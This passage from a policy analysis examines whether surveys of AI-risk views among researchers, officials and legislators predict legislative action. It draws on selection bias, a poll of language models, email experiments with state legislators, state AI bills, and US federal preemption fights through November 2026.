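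### Who chose to answer?

How survey respondents are selected can change risk estimates far more than any difference between these professions seems to. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event at Harvard University answered nearly the same extinction question that AI Impacts had used. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, about ten times the AI authors' 5 percent in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and the question also added the condition that AI development continue "unimpeded".

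AI Impacts has done more to check for selection bias than any surveyor of policy professionals. About 95 percent of the people who answered any question in its 2023 survey finished it, so few could have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Only about 10 percent said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have been committed safety researchers.

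The sample still has some biases, which affect the results in different ways. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond and gave higher estimates of the risk, so a fully representative sample might have shown more concern. Women were also less likely to respond, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to compile its list.

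Nobody has published similar checks on IST's network sample, and groups of colleagues can hold unusual views. In a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, three mathematics professors at the same university gave the highest estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2050, from 60 to 80 percent, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. A survey that reached its respondents through those professors could have a very high median.

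### Are policy professionals repeating what researchers say?

Policy professionals may agree with researchers because they have adopted researchers' estimates. This would be sensible, since few officials can judge the risk of extinction for themselves, but their agreement would then add little evidence about the risk. Their estimates would also rise or fall with researchers' estimates, even if they had seen no new evidence themselves.

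The groups also overlap. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, first author on the IST report, also co-wrote the MIT Delphi study, and many of that study's authors sat on its expert panel. People who move between the groups read the same reports and attend the same meetings, so their estimates are unlikely to be independent.

Chatbots could spread researchers' figures further. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10 percent, the same as the AI authors' median in December 2024. The middle 90 percent of the models' answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than that of the researchers' answers. Eighteen percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, researchers or other experts.

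Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on risk that does not exist among people. The Penta Group survey found that some senior government and congressional staff already consult AI while forming their opinions. A staffer who asks a chatbot about the risk of extinction will probably get an answer near 10 percent, and may not learn that a quarter of the researchers said 1 percent or less.

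No survey of policy professionals appears to have measured how much they rely on researchers' estimates. IST could do so in a future round by asking respondents whether they had already seen an expert survey and comparing the estimates of those who had with those who hadn't.

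## Do stated views predict what policymakers do?

Broad support for regulating AI has poorly predicted how policymakers vote on particular bills. State legislators from both parties voted together for disclosure rules, then split over bills about racial bias. In July 2025, 99 US senators voted to drop a moratorium on state AI laws, but within months Republicans were again trying to override those laws. Nobody appears to have matched individual policymakers' survey answers about AI with their votes, partly because surveyors promise confidentiality. The evidence therefore compares groups rather than individuals.

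### What legislators clicked on

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, two of the researchers behind the state legislator survey, measured legislators' behaviour instead of their opinions. With a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators an invitation to a webinar that December. They wrote six versions of the email and assigned them at random.

Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The control group received only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. Some emails stressed the economic and geopolitical side of AI, and others its social and ethical side.

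Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on the story or fact sheet and who registered for or attended the webinar. Stories raised engagement by 30 percent over the control group, and expert information raised it by about as much. Ethical messages were as effective as economic ones in both parties. This fits the survey, in which similar shares of Democrats and Republicans called ethical risks a major concern.

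The 30 percent is a relative increase. If 10 in every 100 legislators in the control group engaged, about 13 in 100 did so after reading a story. If only 2 in 100 engaged, the increase was less than one legislator per 100. Some of the increase may come from the links themselves, since a busy reader has more reason to open a story about AI than a think tank's home page.

Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more. So did legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law, who may have had more to learn.

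A click on a link in the email shows that someone gave the subject a little time, presumably without knowing that researchers would count the click. Neither a wish to please a surveyor nor a tendency to agree with statements can explain it. The results also include legislators who ignored the email, whereas a survey misses people who don't reply.

But a legislator who wants to stop AI regulation has as much reason to read a fact sheet as one who wants to write a bill, and in some offices an aide probably did the clicking, so a click does not show what the legislator thinks. Similar experiments on other subjects have the same limit. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five trials on addiction policy, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails. In the first two, legislators clicked on a fact sheet more often when the sender included a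 personal story.

The political scientist Adam Zelizer tested whether randomly assigned briefings changed state legislators' positions on real bills. He told the Niskanen Center that he had worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and briefed about 75 legislators in person. Positions on bills are closer to actual decisions than clicks are, so a similar experiment with AI bills would show much more about what legislators do.

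### Five bills in three states

Alongside their survey, Jacobson and colleagues used hearings, floor debates and votes to study four cases of AI regulation. The cases cover five bills, all of which became law.

| Bill | Main requirement | Role of racial bias in the debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to information about software that assesses defendants before trial | Sponsor shifted the focus to transparency | Unanimous |
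| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent when employers use AI to review video interviews | Minor | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Employers report applicants' race if AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | Central | A small group of Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers test their own systems for discrimination and report the results | Central | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Pause on new facial recognition tools for police and public schools, with interim rules | One of several concerns | Republicans divided |

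The first version of Idaho's bill required proof that the software was free of bias. One representative denied that such bias existed. A spokesman for defence lawyers called it "a theoretical potential problem" but said the existing bail system, which disadvantages people without money, was a real injustice. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then argued that the public should at least be able to see how the software worked. The bill narrowly passed its committee, and it passed unanimously only after legislators removed the bias requirement.

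Concern about AI was not the only reason for that vote. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, helped draft the bill. Its members lose business when courts release defendants without bail, and risk assessment software makes such releases easier. Some legislators may have been protecting an established industry from a new competitor.

The first Illinois bill met no serious opposition, and two representatives of the Chamber of Commerce registered their support. The 2021 bill only required employers to report data and set no penalties, but some Republicans thought it an unacceptable burden on small businesses. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water". The bill both raised the subject of race and imposed a new duty, so the vote does not show which of these reduced its support.

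Strictness alone does not seem to have decided the votes on the Colorado bills. If it had, the facial recognition bill should have divided the parties more than the insurance bill. The insurance bill had no enforcement provisions, yet Republicans opposed it as a party. A year later, some of its most vocal opponents voted for the facial recognition bill, which stopped police and schools from acquiring new tools.

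The two bills also differed in other ways, though. The facial recognition bill restricted public agencies, while the insurance bill restricted private companies. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the insurance bill or asked for major changes. Only two witnesses testified against the facial recognition bill, one of them from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software. Two bills are too few to show whether race, lobbying or the choice of target mattered most.

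Of the five votes, only Colorado's in 2022 came after the survey, so it is the only one the survey could have predicted. Few Republicans in the survey thought that the risks of AI crime prediction outweighed its benefits, which might have suggested that Republicans would oppose limits on police technology. Some Colorado Republicans nevertheless voted to limit police use of facial recognition. Facial recognition is a different use of AI, and most of those legislators had probably not taken the survey, but the vote shows that predictions from one AI issue to another can fail.

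Jacobson and colleagues included only bills that became law. Bills that pass usually have more support than bills that fail, so these cases probably overstate how often the parties agree.

A larger set of votes shows the parties moving apart on AI. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, collected more than 1,700 votes by legislators in 32 roll calls on AI bills between 2019 and 2022. Legislators at first voted along party lines less on AI than on other subjects, but by 2022 they voted along party lines more on AI. With only about eight roll calls a year, a few contentious bills could account for much of that change. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support consumer protection bills, while support for bills meant to promote economic development followed no clear party pattern. Parinandi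 later told the Niskanen Center that the study was already dated because its data ended in 2022.

### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from President Trump's tax and spending bill. The original provision would have denied states access to $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure if they regulated AI, according to the Cobb County Courier.

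Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, had championed the moratorium. Its opponents included state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws. That deal collapsed during the final series of votes on amendments, and Blackburn joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell and others in proposing to remove the moratorium.

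The 99 percent of senators who voted to remove the moratorium may not all have opposed it. Cruz voted to remove it, MeriTalk reports, though he had not obviously changed his mind. Once the deal had failed, the moratorium was almost certain to lose, and he had little to gain from voting for it. Other supporters may have voted to remove it for the same reason. Unlike poll respondents, who answer alone, senators can see which side is winning and join it.

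Senators also cast the same vote for different reasons. Axios (2025) reports that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and objected to putting popular internet grants at risk. Blackburn argued that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy, so she did not reject preemption in principle. Cantwell said that removing the moratorium would let senators work together on a national framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

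A senator who wanted strict federal rules, one who wanted the states to decide, and one who wanted to protect broadband money could all vote the same way. The vote is therefore weak evidence of what senators wanted instead of this moratorium, though it is strong evidence that the moratorium had too little support to survive.

In an April 2025 poll, 58 percent of Americans supported strict government regulation of AI, so the public was much less united than senators were in their vote on a single amendment. Senators may have favoured state regulation more than the public did, but such a vote exaggerates agreement too much to show this.

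### What happened to preemption afterwards

By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again promoting language to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The White House and federal agencies then tried to limit state laws without waiting for Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describe the main steps.

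| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Trump orders the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and bars states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House proposes a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| June 2026 | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan release a draft bill that would override state laws for three years |
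| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission votes 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws |
| 23 July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, which would override some state duties on developers of the largest AI models |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan proposes to let stricter state laws stand |

By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law to override state AI laws. A year earlier, only a quarter of senior congressional aides had thought such a law likely to pass in 2026, and the aides' doubts look justified so far.

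The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the 2025 moratorium. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan's November proposal would make the bill a minimum standard, so states could still pass stronger protections.

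Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan, a Democrat, may now advance the bill without Obernolte, a Republican who has not accepted her changes. Both would presumably tell a surveyor that they support federal AI regulation, but they disagree about whether it should replace stricter state laws.

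### Views with a name attached

More than 100 British politicians had backed ControlAI's call for regulation by December 2025. Journalists, colleagues and voters can ask them about it, so a signature is stronger evidence than an anonymous survey answer of what a politician is willing to defend in public. But because the signers were self-selected, their support is much weaker evidence than a survey about Parliament as a whole.

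Signing is less risky for life peers, who never face an election, than for an MP in a marginal seat. A backbencher who criticises her own party's government may hurt her chances of promotion, while an opposition member who criticises it probably doesn't.

Supporters of the same campaign may want different rules. CARE's *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation* reports that Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, wanted an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence until people know how to contain it. Steven Croft, the bishop of Oxford, wanted a watchdog for AI in the public sector and minimum testing standards for companies. Some supporters of one proposal might not vote for the other.

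The signatures ControlAI gathered in private briefings suggest that some politicians will take a public position after hearing the case in person. But the share who sign after a briefing would overstate support in Parliament, because politicians who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who decline. The briefings also had no control group, so some signers may have held the same view beforehand.

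In late 2024, 62 American state legislators from 32 states signed a similar statement, an open letter supporting privacy laws, transparency and human oversight of important AI decisions. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published it. The signers included members from California and Texas, the two large states missing from the 2021–22 survey, but they made up less than 1 percent of all state legislators. They also stated that a model bill by one member would not imply endorsement by the others, which left them free to oppose one another's bills despite agreeing publicly on principles.

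### Are the answers cheap, or do leaders block them?

The first explanation for the gap between stated support and action is that a legislator can tell a surveyor that AI needs regulation without choosing who will pay for it or which companies to annoy. Legislators have to make those choices when they consider a bill, and some of the support disappears. Idaho fits this explanation well, because legislators agreed once the most demanding requirement was removed.

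In Britain, Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Voters could hold the party to this promise after it won power, so breaking it was politically riskier than contradicting an anonymous survey answer. Yet by December 2025, the government had introduced no such law, and a spokesperson told reporters that existing rules already covered AI, according to CARE.

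The other explanation is that the support is real but party leaders, crowded agendas or lobbyists stop it from leading to legislation. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, blames AI companies for persuading governments to delay. CARE also describes pressure on Britain from the US administration. Most of the politicians who signed ControlAI's statement can't act on it alone, since ministers control most of the Commons' time, so their failure to pass a law is little evidence that they were insincere.

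The clearest American case of outside pressure is in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill to require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". A House committee had unanimously supported the bill, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

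The committee vote suggests real support, but members may also have risked little by voting yes. Committee members can please a bill's supporters by passing it, even if they expect the other chamber to stop it and so don't expect to live with the law. The Senate never held a final vote, so it is impossible to know how many senators would have backed the bill.

Fiefia acted consistently with his stated views. He wrote the bill, joined 202 other state lawmakers in a letter against a three-year freeze on state AI laws, and beat a sitting state senator in a June primary. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to bring the bill back in the next session. Having already written a bill is a much safer basis for predicting what a legislator will do than having favoured regulation in a survey.

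Lobbying doesn't always succeed. In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, opposed a broad AI bill in committee and later asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it. Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one after xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, before any court had ruled. Together, the cases suggest that outside pressure matters more in some states than in others, though they don't show what most legislators privately wanted.

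The first explanation seems more convincing for broad survey questions. Many respondents who want AI "regulated" have probably not agreed to any particular duty, so a specific bill can fail without leaders blocking it. Blocking is a better explanation when legislators have supported a specific text, as in Utah. Some bills will also fail because their supporters want different laws, as Trahan and Obernolte now do.

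The new Congress will offer a partial test. If Republican leaders were the main obstacle to federal AI rules, a bill should get further once Democrats control the agenda in January 2027. But the Republican president could still veto it, and the election has changed the members as well as their leaders. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers.

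Surveyors could test the two explanations more directly by asking legislators how they would vote on a specific bill if it reached the floor, and whether they expected their leaders to allow a vote. With respondents' consent, they could later compare the answers with sponsorship records and votes, and publish only totals. If most of those who promised support voted against the bill, they had probably promised it because a survey answer didn't commit them to anything. If the bill had majority support but never reached a vote, it would be more likely that leaders had blocked it.
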